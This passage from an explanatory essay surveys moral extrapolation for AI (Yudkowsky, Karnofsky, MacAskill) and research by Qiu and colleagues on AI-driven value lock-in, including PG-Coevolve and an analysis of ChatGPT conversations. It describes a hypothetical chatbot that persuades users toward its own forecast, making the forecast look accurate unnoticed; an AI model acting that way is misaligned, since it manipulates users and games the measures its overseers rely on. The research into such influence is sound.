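History can provide some evidence about what people would want if they knew more. Clarkson's records, for example, turned some British readers against the slave trade. But nobody can observe what people would want if they knew everything. They might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal who both knew everything about embryos might still disagree. Yudkowsky's AI would then have no shared wish to act on, although a realist would say that one of them was still right.

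Karnofsky's future-proof ethics relies more on general principles. In 2022 he suggested applying a few of them consistently instead of trusting intuitions about each case, aiming at the greatest good for the greatest number, and counting every being that can feel pleasure or pain. These principles help with the open questions. Early embryos would not count because they cannot feel anything, but wild animals would. The case for assisted dying would depend on whether it left people better off.

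Karnofsky defends these principles partly by citing their record. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, argued in about 1785 against punishing homosexual acts, and soon afterwards argued for protecting animals from cruelty. This is better evidence than a trend, because it shows that someone using a method reached conclusions long before most people accepted them. But John Stuart Mill, another leading utilitarian, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians. A fair test would count all the moral positions early utilitarians took, including those that now look bad, though it would still judge the method by present opinion.

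MacAskill doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same moral view. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think future societies are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People with very different ultimate values now agree that health, wealth and peace are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. With much more advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims directly, and their disagreements would matter more. People might also learn what is right and not care enough to do it.

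People who condemn slavery for different reasons may disagree about new cases, so a learner can infer only a limited amount from agreement about past reforms.

### Forecasts that change opinion

Acting on a forecast can also make it more accurate. Suppose acceptance of some practice would reach 50% if nobody interfered. A company predicts 80% and trains a popular chatbot on the predicted views, and the chatbot's influence on its users raises acceptance to 65%. The error falls from 30 points to 15, although nobody has learned anything about the practice. A company that judged its forecasts only by their accuracy might not notice that its chatbot was persuading people.

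Qiu and colleagues designed PG-Coevolve to study such influence. In each round, they trained the stand-in for the public on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers. With DPO, the curved forecast scored 39.0 out of 45 and following scored 36.7. With RLHF, following scored 38.6, but both kinds of forecast damaged the AI so badly that it could not finish. The scores compare the stand-in's beliefs with what people actually came to believe, so an AI would lose points for persuading the stand-in to give up a mistake that people still make today.

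They also argue that extrapolation avoids preserving present values, because the AI learns from a prediction of what people would have thought without its influence. This is true at first, but once people have talked to the AI for some time, their answers reflect that influence, and the next forecast will continue a trend the AI helped create.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how such a loop could go wrong. "Lock-in" means a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way. In the model, each person tries to estimate an unknown quantity by repeatedly taking slightly inaccurate measurements. People tell an AI what they think, and the AI combines their opinions and reports the result. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, though it partly contains their own earlier opinion. They therefore count their own evidence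 twice and become too confident, and the AI passes their overconfidence on to everyone else.

Whether this leads to lock-in depends on how much they trust one another. A trust of 1 means giving another's opinion as much weight as one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. People become locked into a false belief if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

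With 100 users, a trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the right answer through their own measurements.

A realist could treat the unknown quantity as a moral truth, and people's intuitions or their experience of a practice as measurements of it. An antirealist can apply the model only to factual questions that bear on morality, such as how much hens suffer in cages. Either way, agreement produced by such a loop would be poor evidence, for the same reason that countries copying one another's laws provide few independent cases.

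The evidence that this is happening is still weak. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. On every topic, their views converged near one extreme. But simulated people may be much easier to influence than real ones, and these had no new evidence of their own to consider.

The researchers also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with versions of ChatGPT over one year. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety declined over the year among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one. For the most active users, six measures of variety all suggested a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this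 evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

A randomised experiment would be more informative, as they suggest. Researchers could give some people an altered chatbot and others the usual one, then follow both groups' moral views for several years. The difference between the groups would show how much of a predicted change the chatbot had caused.
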